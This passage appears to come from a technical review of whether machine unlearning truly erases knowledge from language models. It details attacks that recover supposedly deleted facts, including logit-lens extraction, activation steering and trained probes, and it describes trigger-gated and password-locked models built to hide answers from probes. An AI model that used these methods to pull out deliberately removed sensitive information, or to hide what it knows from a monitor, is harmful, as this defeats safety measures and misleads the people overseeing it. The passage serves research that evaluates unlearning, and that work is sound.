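| UNSIR | 0.0% | 54.2% | 23.9% |
| SSD | 0.0% | 70.2% | 97.4% |
| POUR-D | 0.0% | 70.2% | 96.5% |
| Amnesiac | 0.0% | 74.7% | 97.5% |
| POUR-P | 0.0% | 83.4% | 98.1% |

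The retrained network is the important baseline for comparison. It had not learned the airplane class, yet the probe recognised 45 percent of airplanes in it, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing among ten classes. Features that help to identify birds and ships evidently help with airplanes too, once a probe has labelled examples to learn from. SCRUB's 46 percent is far above chance but almost the same as the retrained network's result, so it does not indicate a leak.

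Networks treated with SSD, POUR-D, Amnesiac and POUR-P scored 25 to 38 points above the retrained network and still recognised the other classes. This is good evidence that these methods left information about airplanes behind. UNSIR's result is harder to interpret because the method badly damaged the network, as the last column shows.

SCRUB's result is not entirely reassuring either. Yong and colleagues also measured how similar each network's hidden states for airplanes were to those of retrained networks, on a scale where 1 means the same geometry. Retrained networks scored 0.80 against one another. The original scored 0.58 and SCRUB 0.52, so SCRUB had moved the hidden states further from the retrained ones. That change could be damage rather than memory, but the linear probe did not detect it.

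### Probe accuracy needs a null

Rupa and Andy argue that, in general, a probe's accuracy means little without a *null*, the score it would get if there were nothing to find. Pythia-70M can recite the MIT software licence almost word for word. Rupa and Andy wrote a paraphrase that the model had not memorised, beginning "Permission is explicitly denied", and trained a probe to distinguish the two texts. It did so perfectly, but any probe could do that from the difference in wording alone.

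They therefore trained the probe on several such pairs and tested it on a pair it had not seen, so it had to find something that memorised texts have in common. They compared the results with two nulls. With shuffled labels, accuracy was close to 50 percent. When the probe had to separate two sets of paraphrases, neither of them memorised, accuracy reached about 70 percent in GPT-2 Medium and 80 percent in Mistral-7B. Using only the shuffled-label null would therefore have led them to mistake differences between sets of texts for evidence of memory.

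After subtracting the paraphrase null, the average gap was 35 percentage points in Pythia-70M, 19 in GPT-2 Medium and 30 in Mistral-7B. Not all of this gap reflects memory. On a slightly smaller set of texts, it was 32 points in Pythia-70M and 19 points in an untrained copy with random weights. Later layers give stronger evidence of memory. In the last layer, the gap was 24 points in the trained model and slightly below zero in the untrained one.

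Rupa and Andy then applied unlearning methods to Pythia-70M and concluded that none of them reached the memorised trace. The probe scored 0.929 on the original model, 0.929 after gradient ascent, NPO or training to refuse, and 0.857 after RMU. But 0.929 means only 13 right out of 14, and in their permutation test with shuffled labels, the best of five layers reached that score about one time in twenty. A single layer chosen in advance would reach it by chance less often, but with so few texts, these scores are still weak evidence that the trace survived.

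Their best evidence comes from a tiny transformer that had memorised nine secrets. They trained it to imitate a second model that had never seen the secrets. Its probability of reciting a secret then fell to almost nothing, but the probe still scored 0.922 on it, compared with at most 0.661 on the second model, the never-learned reference. Some trace of the earlier training had therefore survived, but the secrets themselves may be gone, because the probe only detects whether a prompt belongs to the memorised set.

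Rupa and Andy also found that a probe's accuracy can wrongly suggest erasure. After they trained Pythia-70M to suppress the probe's signal, a freshly fitted probe got every held-out text wrong. Flipping its answers would get every text right, so the information was still there even though an accuracy of zero looks like perfect forgetting. They recommend reporting the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy. With seven texts, this raises the null, the average score of a probe that guesses at random, from 0.5 to about 0.66.

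### A readout that falls to the baseline

In September 2026, the month in which Reisizadeh and colleagues reported that unlearned knowledge was still decodable, another study reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a forensic technique that presents a suspect with the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger response to the true one. The method, called PIR, presents a model with a multiple-choice question and records the hidden state $x_{q,j}$ at the last token of each option $j$. From a set $K$ of questions that the model can answer, it computes the average difference between the correct option $c$ and the $k-1$ wrong ones:

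$$w = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{q\in K}\Big(x_{q,c} - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq c} x_{q,j}\Big).$$

For a new question, PIR picks the option with the largest $x_{q,j}\cdot w$. As few as ten known questions were enough to find a good direction $w$ in Gemma 2 9B.

On four-option questions that the models did not know, PIR picked the correct option 28 to 40 percent of the time across eight models, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Dingeto used PIR's accuracy on these questions as the baseline. When a prompt told the models to answer wrongly, PIR still found the right option for 70 to 87 percent of the questions they knew. It scored 93 percent on a model that answered properly only when given a password.

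There is some evidence that the models use this direction. Adding it to the hidden states of a wrong option made Gemma 2 9B choose that option 19 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for random directions. Dingeto could not show that the model needs the direction to answer.

The results after unlearning were very different. The table gives PIR's accuracy on WMDP questions.

| Model | Method | Before | After | 95% interval after |
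|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | RMU | 85% | 39% | 30–49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RMU | 85% | 36% | 31–41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NPO | 85% | 38% | 33–44% |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | RMU | 91% | 46% | 39–52% |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | NPO | 91% | 51% | 44–58% |

The baseline was 35 percent for Gemma and Qwen, so PIR could no longer distinguish the unlearned answers from answers those models had never known. Dingeto calls this *erasure* and defines the term behaviourally. Knowledge is concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without changing the weights, and erased if none can.

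### How far the two studies disagree

Both studies tested RMU and NPO on hazardous biology in Zephyr-7B-beta, and their results there hardly conflict. PIR's accuracy fell by about 40 points but not to the usual baseline, and Dingeto describes the NPO result as a partial drop. Reisizadeh and colleagues also found some readable knowledge in Zephyr. The main disagreement is over how to interpret the full drops in Gemma and Qwen, two models that Reisizadeh and colleagues did not test.

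Differences between the decoders could explain much of the difference in results. PIR reads one direction and does not train on the forgotten answers, while Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a whole output matrix on most of the forget set. RMU changes the hidden states, which could move the information away from PIR's direction without destroying it, and a larger decoder trained on the changed states might learn to read it again. But the larger decoder could equally be supplying answers it learned in training. Training it only on facts the model still knows, then testing it on the forgotten ones, would help distinguish these two explanations.

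In one of Dingeto's own experiments, PIR missed knowledge that was still in the model's weights. Dingeto trained a version of Gemma to answer wrongly unless it saw a trigger, and also to flatten the signal that PIR reads. With the trigger, the model still answered 71 percent of questions correctly. Without it, PIR scored 34 percent against a baseline of 31 percent, and a nonlinear probe did no better. Unlike this training, RMU does not target PIR, but it also acts directly on hidden states, so it could produce the same false negative.

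This explanation is less convincing for NPO, which acts on output probabilities, so the NPO result on Qwen is better evidence of a real loss. But Dingeto notes that the Qwen and Zephyr models, which others had unlearned, had forgotten more than the intended subject, so PIR may have been picking up broad damage. In a cleaner run, Dingeto used RMU to remove only cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma. PIR fell to 34 percent on cybersecurity, but only from 91 to 68 percent on biology. The readout had therefore not simply stopped working, though even this run did some damage outside its target.

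Dingeto's baseline is the readout's performance on questions the model never knew, while Reisizadeh and colleagues' baseline is the model's own output. A decoder could beat the second baseline but not the first, as a probe on a retrained image classifier does when it recognises 45 percent of airplanes and the network's own output recognises none. The generative decoders' scores can't be compared with PIR's baseline until someone runs those decoders on a model that never learned the answers.

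The rest of the difference comes from the definitions. Reisizadeh and colleagues count a fact as retained if any decoder can extract it from the hidden states, while Dingeto's criterion depends on which prompts someone has tried. "Prompt" can include the learned prefixes that recovered edited facts, and even asking the same question many times, since neither changes the weights. When Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 64 answers per question from their RMU model on TOFU, at least one matched the truth for 97 percent of questions. The original model reached only 84 percent, so many of the matches were probably lucky guesses, and the 97 percent figure alone doesn't establish that RMU is a case of concealment on TOFU.

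Dingeto accepts that a little retraining can bring back some unlearned knowledge and does not claim that the knowledge has left the weights. "Erasure" in this sense is compatible with an access failure. The mice given anisomycin would meet a similar definition of erasure, because the shock box no longer triggered their memory, even though shining light on the right cells did.

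## Extracting edited facts from a model's intermediate layers

The *logit lens* applies a model's own output matrix to an intermediate hidden state. It requires no training, so any answer it produces must come from the model or the prompt, whereas a trained probe may supply answers of its own. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?*, used the logit lens to recover facts that ROME and MEMIT were supposed to have deleted, and knew of no earlier attempt to do so. This is *whitebox extraction*, meaning that it requires access to a model's weights and hidden states as well as its outputs. They recovered many of the deleted answers but did not measure how often the method produces answers that a model never knew.

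### Reading an intermediate layer

A model normally uses its output matrix $U$ only after the last layer. The logit lens uses it after an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$D^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,\phi(h^{(\ell)})\big).$$

Here $\phi$ is the normalisation that the model applies just before its output matrix, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. $D^{(\ell)}$ therefore gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, as if the model had stopped at layer $\ell$. These distributions usually move towards the model's actual prediction over successive layers. In an edited model, the old answer may become fairly probable in the middle layers and then disappear before the last layer.

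The logit lens works only if the middle layers represent a word in roughly the same direction as the last layer does. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that this condition often doesn't hold. The lens gave no plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, even though nothing had been removed from either model. A low reading can therefore result from a failure of the lens, even when the model still stores the fact.

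The tuned lens corrects for this with extra training, but that training brings back part of the problem with probes. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared the tuned lens with the logit lens on a version of Llama 3.1 trained on TOFU's fictional authors. To find where each answer formed, they copied the model's hidden state, one layer at a time, into a second model that had never learned some of those authors. They looked for the earliest layer from which the second model always produced the right token. The logit lens identified this layer more accurately than the tuned lens. Kim and colleagues suspect that a trained lens can predict the answer before the model has computed it.

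The layer also varied widely between inputs, so a test that reads the same few layers for every fact will miss some answers.

### Choosing twenty candidates

Patil and colleagues count a fact as extracted if the right answer $y_i$ is anywhere in a list $C_i$ of $B$ candidates. The success rate over $N$ facts is

$$\text{AttackSuccess@}B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\,y_i \in C_i\,],$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the answer is in the list and 0 otherwise. They call $B$ the budget and mostly set it to 20. Their reasons come from security. Someone breaking into an account can try twenty passwords, and someone harassing a person can write to twenty email addresses. A person who has asked for their work address to be deleted would also not be satisfied if the model reliably gave it among twenty possibilities.

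They built the list in two ways. *Head projection* takes the $k$ most probable tokens at each layer in a chosen set $L$:

$$C = \bigcup_{\ell\in L}\text{top-}k\big(D^{(\ell)}\big).$$

*Probability delta* takes the tokens whose probability rises or falls most from one layer to the next:

$$C = \bigcup_{\ell\in L}\text{top-}k\big(D^{(\ell+1)}-D^{(\ell)}\big)\,\cup\,\text{bottom-}k\big(D^{(\ell+1)}-D^{(\ell)}\big).$$

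Suppose the probability of "the" rises from 30 to 31 percent between two layers, while the probability of the deleted answer, "Spain", rises from 1 to 9 percent. With one candidate per layer, head projection picks "the", the most probable token at both layers. Probability delta picks "Spain", because its probability rose by eight points rather than one.

Patil and colleagues chose the layers and the value of $k$ using 100 separate development facts. For GPT-J, head projection worked best with the top four tokens from each of layers 17 to 21. Probability delta worked best with the two tokens whose probability rose most at each of ten layers, leaving out tokens whose probability fell. This tuning adjusted only a few settings, so it cannot have stored any answers.

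They also tried a method that needs no access to the model's internals. They asked each question in four paraphrases and sampled five answers to each paraphrase, again producing twenty candidates.

### What came back after ROME and MEMIT

The main experiments tested GPT-J, a model with about 6 billion weights, on 587 facts from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE, a collection of short questions and answers based on Wikipedia. Every answer was a single token. Patil and colleagues deleted one fact at a time by editing the model to output the word "dummy" instead of the answer. The edits worked almost perfectly by the usual measure. On CounterFact, ROME achieved 99.6 percent of the possible increase in the probability of "dummy".

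Probability delta still found the deleted CounterFact answer 38 percent of the time with twenty candidates and 18 percent with one. Head projection found it 37 percent of the time and rephrasing 29 percent. Success rates were higher after MEMIT, at 73 percent for probability delta on CounterFact and 89 percent for head projection on zsRE. MEMIT may leave more of the deleted information recoverable because it spreads its changes over several layers. Patil and colleagues point out that its edits were also weaker, as expected from the algebra of the two methods.

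The position of the edit gives some idea of where the answers came from. ROME changed layer 6 of GPT-J, but head projection read layers 17 to 21, so the old answer appeared at least eleven layers after the edit. The layers in between may have supplied it from traces that ROME didn't change, which would agree with the masking experiments of Holmov and colleagues. They may also have produced a plausible answer from the wording of the question.

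The method also works on models other than GPT-J. Patil and colleagues had success rates of 34 percent on GPT-2 XL and 63 percent on Llama 2, where ROME's edits were less effective. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) has since applied the lens to Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models edited with ROME and MEMIT.

### Training a model to pass the test

Patil and colleagues next changed the edit's training objective to try to prevent extraction. The table gives the share of CounterFact answers they recovered from GPT-J after editing it with ROME, with twenty candidates each time.

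| What the edit aimed for | Head projection | Probability delta | Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output "dummy" | 36.8% | 37.7% | 29.0% |
| Make the true answer improbable | 22.2% | 25.4% | 22.8% |
| Output a false answer | 99.2% | 99.8% | 20.1% |
| Keep the true answer out of the lens's top tokens | 4.4% | 20.3% | 27.8% |
| Make the lens's probabilities as even as possible | 1.7% | 2.4% | 27.9% |
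| Make the answer improbable for paraphrases too | 56.4% | 60.7% | 29.3% |

Evening out the lens's probabilities was the best defense against attacks that use the lens. It cut the success rate of the probability delta attack from 38 to 2.4 percent, but rephrasing the prompt worked almost as often as before. Someone who tested these models only with the lens would have concluded that nearly all the facts were gone.

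The fall in the lens's reading to 2.4 percent does not establish that the edit erased the facts. Rephrasing could have succeeded partly by guessing. If all of its successes were guesses, the lens might have been detecting guesses too, and the fall would not be evidence about stored facts. If some of the successes came from memory, those facts survived the edit even though the lens could barely detect them afterward.

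Smaller changes in method also affected extraction. Keeping the answer out of the lens's top tokens blocked head projection, which looks at those tokens, but probability delta still succeeded 20 percent of the time. Training on paraphrases prevented extraction with those paraphrases but not with new ones. Patil and colleagues could make rephrasing succeed less often by editing more aggressively, but this lowered the model's accuracy on related facts by about 28 points.

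In their rephrasing test, Patil and colleagues gave the paraphrasing program the whole sentence, including the answer, and cut the answer off the end afterwards. This weakens the test, because a paraphrase might contain a hint that the original question lacked and that an outsider who did not know the answer could not have produced.

Kim and colleagues' unlearning method, TULIP, also trains directly against the lens. At the layer where an answer forms, it makes the hidden state perpendicular to that answer's row in the output matrix, so the lens scores the answer zero. A low lens reading after TULIP would only confirm that the training met its objective. Kim and colleagues relied on other tests, including rephrased questions.

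### How often would an unknown fact turn up?

Patil and colleagues tested only facts that GPT-J knew, meaning that the model's continuation contained the answer and the model gave that answer a probability of at least 2 percent. This makes sense for a study of deletion, since a model must hold a fact before it can be deleted. But neither the main results nor the appendix gives a success rate for facts the model did not know, so the test has no reported false-positive rate.

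That rate could be high, because a question about someone's native language has fairly few likely answers, and a model can list several of them without knowing anything about the person. Holmov and colleagues' CounterFact edits had about 24 different true answers per relation. If all 24 were equally likely, a list with seven different answers of the right kind would contain the true one 7/24, or 29 percent, of the time. The actual rate depends on how many of the twenty candidates are different answers of the right kind, since the lens also turns up common words and may repeat the same token at several layers.

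Suppose the rate for never-known facts is 30 percent, and the test finds 38 percent of the facts that survive an edit. The likelihood ratio for a hit is then

$$\frac{P(\text{hit}\mid\text{stored})}{P(\text{hit}\mid\text{never known})} = \frac{0.38}{0.30} \approx 1.27.$$

After a hit, someone who began at even odds should move only to about 56 percent in favour of storage. A miss has a likelihood ratio of 0.62/0.70, or 0.89, and moves them to 47 percent. On these figures, testing a single fact provides too little evidence to justify much effort.

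A whole set of facts would be more informative. With 587 deleted and 587 never-known facts, a difference of eight points would be nearly three standard errors, which is good evidence that some of the deleted facts survived. It would not identify which ones. If erased facts turned up as often as never-known ones, at least 11 percent of the deleted facts must have survived, because

$$\frac{0.38-0.30}{1-0.30} \approx 0.11.$$

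More could have survived, since the lens may miss some of them.

Making the test better at finding stored facts also helps only up to a point, because with a false-positive rate of 30 percent, the likelihood ratio for a hit could be at most 1/0.30, or about 3.3, even if the test found every stored fact. This matters for the strangest row in the table, where the edit wrote in a false answer and the lens found the true one more than 99 percent of the time. Changing Pierre Curie's field to "medicine" might make the middle layers produce other fields of study, in which case physics would appear whether or not the model remembered it. After the same kind of edit on zsRE, head projection found the true answer only 21 percent of the time, and probability delta found it 45 percent of the time.

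Probability delta succeeded 18 percent of the time with a budget of one candidate, which may be stronger evidence of storage than a 38 percent success rate with twenty. A random choice among 24 equally likely answers would be right about 4 percent of the time, so the single-candidate result gives a likelihood ratio of a little over 4. The true ratio is probably lower because some answers are much more common than others. A security researcher would find the 38 percent more alarming.

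Kim and colleagues measured a false-positive rate, though for a different task. Their second model had never learned about the relevant TOFU authors, but it still predicted 61 percent of the tokens in the answers about them. It could do this because it was given the question and the correct answer up to each token, and much of an answer is ordinary grammar or repeats the question. After they copied in hidden states from the model that had learned about the authors, it predicted 100 percent. For a token picked at random, even this perfect score gives a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.61, or about 1.6. The informative tokens are the other 39 percent, which the second model could not predict without the copied states.

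Patil and colleagues could have estimated a rate for CounterFact from data they already had. Only 34 percent of the facts with single-token answers counted as known for GPT-J, which left the other 66 percent for comparison. The estimate would probably be somewhat low, because the comparison facts exclude any that the model guessed correctly, and some of the "known" facts may have been lucky guesses, especially with a threshold of 2 percent.

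### Questions about pictures

In *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs*, Patil, Sung and colleagues (2025) extended the method to models that take both images and text. Their benchmark, UnLOK-VQA, has 500 questions about pictures whose answers require some outside knowledge, such as the name of a street in a photograph. They deleted answers from LLaVA-v1.5-7B by retraining a small part of one layer, and again allowed twenty candidates.

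When the edit only made the answer improbable, head projection recovered 30.0 percent of the answers. Rephrasing the question and replacing the picture with a newly generated one recovered 45.5 percent, more than changing either alone. Keeping the answer out of the lens's top tokens reduced these figures to 3.6 and 15.7 percent, whereas in 2023 the same kind of protection had hardly affected how much rephrasing recovered.

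After the model was fine-tuned on random data unrelated to the deleted facts, head projection recovered 12.1 percent of the answers, up from 3.6 percent. (Another table in the paper gives 5.2 percent for what appears to be the same test.) The new data are unlikely to have taught the model the answers, so some of them may have been in the weights all along, in a form that head projection could not detect.

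A return to ordinary guessing could also explain the rise. The edit had trained the model to keep one answer out of the lens's top tokens. If later training weakened that effect, the answer could reappear among the plausible candidates even if the model no longer remembered it. A photograph may also contain clues that make the answer easier to guess. As in 2023, the benchmark tested only facts that the model had known, so it does not distinguish between these explanations.

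The lens also worked better when Patil and colleagues did not defend against it. Fine-tuning on unrelated data then raised head projection's success rate from 30.0 to 41.2 percent. A more elaborate version of probability delta, which compared the changes between layers with one another, did no better than the original.

### When a low reading is taken for removal

Some researchers now use the lens to argue the opposite, that knowledge has gone. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, wanted unlearning in a few languages to carry over to others. They trained Llama 3.1 on exam questions in seven languages, then used RMU to make it forget the high-school chemistry questions. They used only the English, Spanish and Portuguese versions for unlearning and restricted RMU's changes to a single layer.

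At layer 9, RMU cut the model's accuracy on chemistry questions from 86 to 2 percent in English and from 64 percent to zero in Hindi, which RMU had not used. The model kept most of its accuracy in history and law. The average probability of the right answer in English, as measured by the lens, also fell, from 29.39 to 1.50 percent. Li and colleagues concluded that the method had removed the knowledge from the model's internal representations and had not merely suppressed the output.

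The reading from before the model learned the questions casts doubt on this. At that stage, the lens gave the right answer an average probability of 23.04 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from an even split among four options. If unlearning had only removed what the model learned in training, the figure should have returned to about 23 percent. Its fall to 1.50 percent suggests that the model's hidden states no longer led to any of the usual answers. We would expect RMU to cause this, since it pushes hidden states towards a random vector.

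The lens was not very sensitive to the knowledge. Training raised the model's accuracy on the English questions by 74 points, from 12 to 86 percent, but raised the lens's probability by only about 6 points. Most of that probability was there before the model could answer the questions, so most of its later fall cannot be due to the model losing what it had learned.

Li and colleagues also interpret similar falls in two ways. When they applied RMU at layer 2, the lens's probability for history and law questions in Hindi fell from 30.05 to 3.47 percent. They describe this fall as damage to the model's ability to represent that material, which RMU was not supposed to remove. A low reading for chemistry could be the same kind of damage, confined to that subject. The good results on history and law at layer 9 show that the disruption there was selective, but this kind of disruption can still leave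 a fact in the weights.

The experiments support a narrower conclusion than removal. The effect extended to languages not used in RMU, so the model was doing more than refusing particular English sentences. Applying RMU at layer 30 didn't change the accuracy or the lens reading much, so the lens could at least distinguish an intervention that had an effect from one that did not. Showing removal would also have required testing whether other methods could recover the answers.

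*FALCON* (2025) draws the same inference as Li and colleagues. It reports that lens readings on an unlearned model, Yi-6B-Chat, stayed close to the model's own low accuracy, and treats this as part of its evidence that knowledge was removed more permanently. But *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), which Li and colleagues cite for their lens method, contains a clear counterexample. RMU had reduced a model's accuracy on cybersecurity questions from 42.6 to 27.7 percent. The lens reached only 30.0 percent at the best layer, but several other recovery tests brought the model's accuracy back to nearly 42 percent.

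## Steering activations to bring a fact back

Activation steering adds a vector to a model's hidden states and can change its output, whereas the logit lens only reads those states. If a model has stopped naming Harry Potter's best friend but names him under steering, the name may have been in its weights all along.

Steering differs from shining light on engram cells in two ways. In the mice, researchers labelled the cells while the memory was forming. Nobody marks a model's activations when it learns a fact, so researchers have to build the steering vector afterwards, and what a recovery proves depends on what they built it from. Light also makes the labelled cells fire regardless of what the mouse is looking at, whereas steering adds the vector to a hidden state that the question has already produced.

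### Subtracting the same question with other names

Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering*, built the vector from the question itself. They copied each question many times, replacing the names that belonged to the forgotten topic with unrelated ones. GPT-4 suggested 5 to 25 replacements for each name. For a question $q$ with $N$ renamed copies $q_1, \dots, q_N$, the steering vector is

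$$s = h(q) - \bar h, \qquad \bar h = \frac{h(q_1) + \dots + h(q_N)}{N},$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, at the chosen layer, from which the model produces the first token of its answer. The subtraction cancels much of what the versions share, such as their grammar, and leaves what the name "Harry Potter" contributes. Seyitoğlu and colleagues multiplied the vector by a coefficient $c$, which was 2 in the main experiment, and added it back just before the model's final layer. They did this for the first token of the answer only, because that token strongly affects the rest.

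Both terms come from the unlearned model, so the vector contains nothing that this model did not compute. The steered hidden state is

$$h(q) + c\,s = \bar h + (1+c)\,\big(h(q) - \bar h\big).$$

With $c=2$, steering triples the difference that the name makes to the activations. Suppose "Ron" scores 2 as the answer to the original question and 0 when the question uses other names, while "Jack" scores 3 in both cases. Without steering, the model answers "Jack". If the last layer changes the scores in proportion to the activations, steering raises "Ron" to 6 and leaves "Jack" at 3, so the model answers "Ron".

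Recovering a fact this way is better evidence that the model still stores it than recovering it with hidden states from before the unlearning, because the only outside information used is which words to replace. But the method also amplifies anything else the name suggests, including a nationality that any reader could guess from it.

### One success and two failures

The successful test used "Who's Harry Potter", the version of Llama 2 trained to forget the books. Seyitoğlu and colleagues asked it 62 questions that the original model could easily answer and sampled 2,000 answers to each, with the randomness set high. They wanted a method that someone without the answers could use, so they scored each answer by how often its most frequent word appeared among the samples. The AUC of these scores was 0.98 for the original model, 0.75 for the unlearned model and 0.92 for the unlearned model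 with steering.

Those figures measure how well frequency identifies the right answers, not how many answers were right. The share of right answers also rose for many questions, though it fell slightly for a few. The 0.75 means the model was already leaking a good deal without steering.

The method failed on TOFU. Seyitoğlu and colleagues made the small model Phi-1.5 forget two invented authors, then tested it with 40 questions about them. For almost every question, steering either lowered the share of right answers or left it unchanged.

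Steering also failed to bring back facts that ROME had replaced in GPT-2 XL. Seyitoğlu and colleagues made 20 edits to CounterFact facts, such as a person's citizenship or mother tongue, and looked at the next-token probabilities where the answer was a single token. Steering made the false answer less likely and spread the probability more evenly, but the true answer did not return to the top. It was among the 40 most likely tokens in two examples, "The mother tongue of Go Hyeon-jeong is" and "Tapio Kantanen is a citizen of". The researchers attribute this to the names, which hint at Korean and Finland.

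They suggest that the difference came from how broadly the model had learned about each subject. A model can connect Harry Potter to his best friend in many ways, through their school, their adventures and the many articles about them, whereas it may have learned an invented author's birthplace from a single sentence. On this view, steering towards Harry Potter restores access to many related facts, but steering towards the author doesn't help because the model has no such connections to use.

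*The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) points out that "Who's Harry Potter" works by redirecting questions about the books to anonymised answers. Another explanation is that unlearning taught the model to treat Harry Potter like a character with some other name, and subtracting the activations for other names almost exactly reverses this. The three experiments differed in model, unlearning method and breadth, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

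### Later attempts

Peleg and colleagues repeated the attack on two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B, with Harry Potter, Star Wars and William Shakespeare as the topics to forget. They tried five unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU. Only gradient ascent consistently brought the AUC under steering close to chance level (0.5) in all three models.

This is weaker evidence that the knowledge survived than it appears. An AUC above 0.5 does not isolate the effect of steering, since the original Harry Potter model scored 0.75 without steering. The near-chance result for gradient ascent is also weak evidence that the facts were erased. Peleg and colleagues used gradient ascent alone, which could damage a model so badly that the attack would fail even if the model still held the facts.

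The best result so far comes from a different kind of vector, and it concerns the invented authors on whom the first method had failed. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B on TOFU, then made them forget two authors at a time by training them to prefer replies like "I don't know". To build the vector, they went back to the model from before unlearning and made a copy of it forget some *other* authors. They compared the hidden states of the two models on English questions about those other authors. The average difference at each layer, scaled to length 1, is a direction $g$ that represents what unlearning does to a hidden state in general. In the model that had forgotten the original two authors, they pushed the hidden state $h$ of the question's last token the opposite way:

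$$h' = h - \alpha\,\|h\|\,g.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the push is half as long as the hidden state itself. They applied it at three consecutive layers.

Steering the activations recovered a little over half of the performance lost on English questions in Qwen, and about 90 percent in Gemma. Vectors built from English questions also recovered some answers in the other four languages, especially Chinese. Random vectors of the same length produced small and less consistent gains. Xiang and colleagues think any large change to the activations, whatever its direction, somewhat weakens the effect of unlearning.

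The vector can hardly have supplied the facts, because it came from questions about other people and was the same for every question about the forgotten authors. The same reasoning applies to the learned prefixes for edited models. Guessing does not seem to explain the recovery either. Qwen's score on English questions fell from 93 to about 3 after unlearning, and regaining half of that loss brings it back to about 48. Versions of Qwen that had learned the same facts only in another language scored between 8 and 16 on the English questions, which gives a rough idea of how well a model can score without having read the English answers.

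Xiang and colleagues chose the steering strength and the number of layers by looking at the forgotten questions themselves. They did this deliberately to estimate the most an attacker could extract, so the figures are an upper bound. The main experiments also trained the model to decline to answer, so the steering vector may mostly undo a refusal, which would reveal little about methods that aim to destroy a fact. Xiang and colleagues report the same pattern after gradient ascent and NPO, which do not train a model to refuse, so those results are more relevant to whether the fact is still stored.

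These results also change how to read the earlier failure on TOFU. Steering can bring back narrow facts, so the forgotten knowledge doesn't have to be broad. The failure with Phi-1.5 may have been a false negative, caused by using a vector that pointed towards the author instead of one that pointed away from the unlearning. Or Phi-1.5 may really have lost the facts. Telling which is true would require trying the second kind of vector on the same model.

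### Topic, answer or transplant

Recovering a fact by steering is evidence that the model stored it only if the vector did not supply the answer. Vectors can carry content. In *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026), one group of vectors made models mention cats, coffee or music while answering unrelated questions. A vector built from sentences about Ron Weasley could likewise make a model answer "Ron" to a question about Harry Potter's best friend, and also to one about the capital of France.

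Other vectors carry an operation. Ye and colleagues built such vectors for 16 relations, including antonyms. If one vector makes a model answer "small" to "big" and "low" to "high", the vector holds the instruction to give opposites and the model has to supply the words. The direction that Xiang and colleagues used also carries an operation. The vectors of Seyitoğlu and colleagues are harder to classify because each question has its own vector, but the unlearned model computed all of them.

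Copying activations from the original model is a different procedure altogether. Let $h_o$ be the original model's hidden state for a question and $h_u$ the unlearned model's. The vector $h_o - h_u$ looks like any other steering vector, but adding it gives

$$h_u + (h_o - h_u) = h_o,$$

so the later layers receive exactly what the original model would have given them. Ye and colleagues found that the hidden states that steer best come from the moment just before a model produces the target content. In the original model, that is where the answer is about to appear, so a vector taken from there may well contain it.

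Copying hidden states into a model can be a very misleading test of whether it stores a fact. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, copied states produced perfect answers even in a model that had never learned about the authors in the questions. If copying always succeeds in a model without the fact, then success in an unlearned model has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that the fact is still stored.

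Rejecting every method that uses an earlier copy of the model would be too strict. Xiang and colleagues also needed one. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes a small network in which training suppressed one output. That output passed through a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose the network computes 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 for three inputs, then adds a *bias*, a fixed number, of −1. All three results are negative, so the output is zero each time. Changing the bias back to 0 restores the three values. The restored bias is a single number and cannot contain three different answers, so the network must still have been computing them.

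In the *Hidden not Deleted* experiment, restoring the saved bias only partly exposed the suppressed feature. When training could also change the network's internal representation, the same repair could fail. Failure of the repair is therefore poor evidence that the feature was lost. The paper does not claim that unlearning in language models follows the same pattern, but its experiment suggests a usable rule for interpreting repairs. The result depends on whether the material from the earlier model could distinguish one answer from another by itself.

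### Controls for a steering test

The mouse experiments had controls for the shocks and for the place. A steering test needs similar controls, run at the same layers and strengths as the test itself.

| Comparison | What a gain would mean |
|---|---|
| Random vectors of the same length | Any large push disturbs the unlearning |
| A vector built for another topic | The effect does not depend on the topic |
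| The fact's own vector, added to unrelated questions | If the same answer appears, the vector carries it |
| The same multiple-choice options with new letters | If the model follows the old letter, the vector carries a letter |
| The whole procedure on a model that never learned the fact | The question, the vector or guessing supplies the answer |

Seyitoğlu and colleagues' main results include none of these comparisons. Xiang and colleagues ran the one with random vectors, and their real vector was built for authors other than the one being asked about. A gain from a vector built for the wrong topic counts against a claim to have reactivated one particular memory, but it also makes it less likely that the vector supplied the answer.

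The row about letters comes from *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026). They built vectors from questions with options labelled A, B and C, then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. On NormBank, a dataset of judgments about social norms, the vectors pushed the models towards the old letter more than towards the old meaning. On another dataset, Social Chemistry 101, the reverse was true. Gao and colleagues conclude that a gain with one set of labels does not identify what a vector controls. If a multiple-choice question tests for a forgotten fact, a vector that favours "B" could seem to recover the fact whenever B is the right answer.

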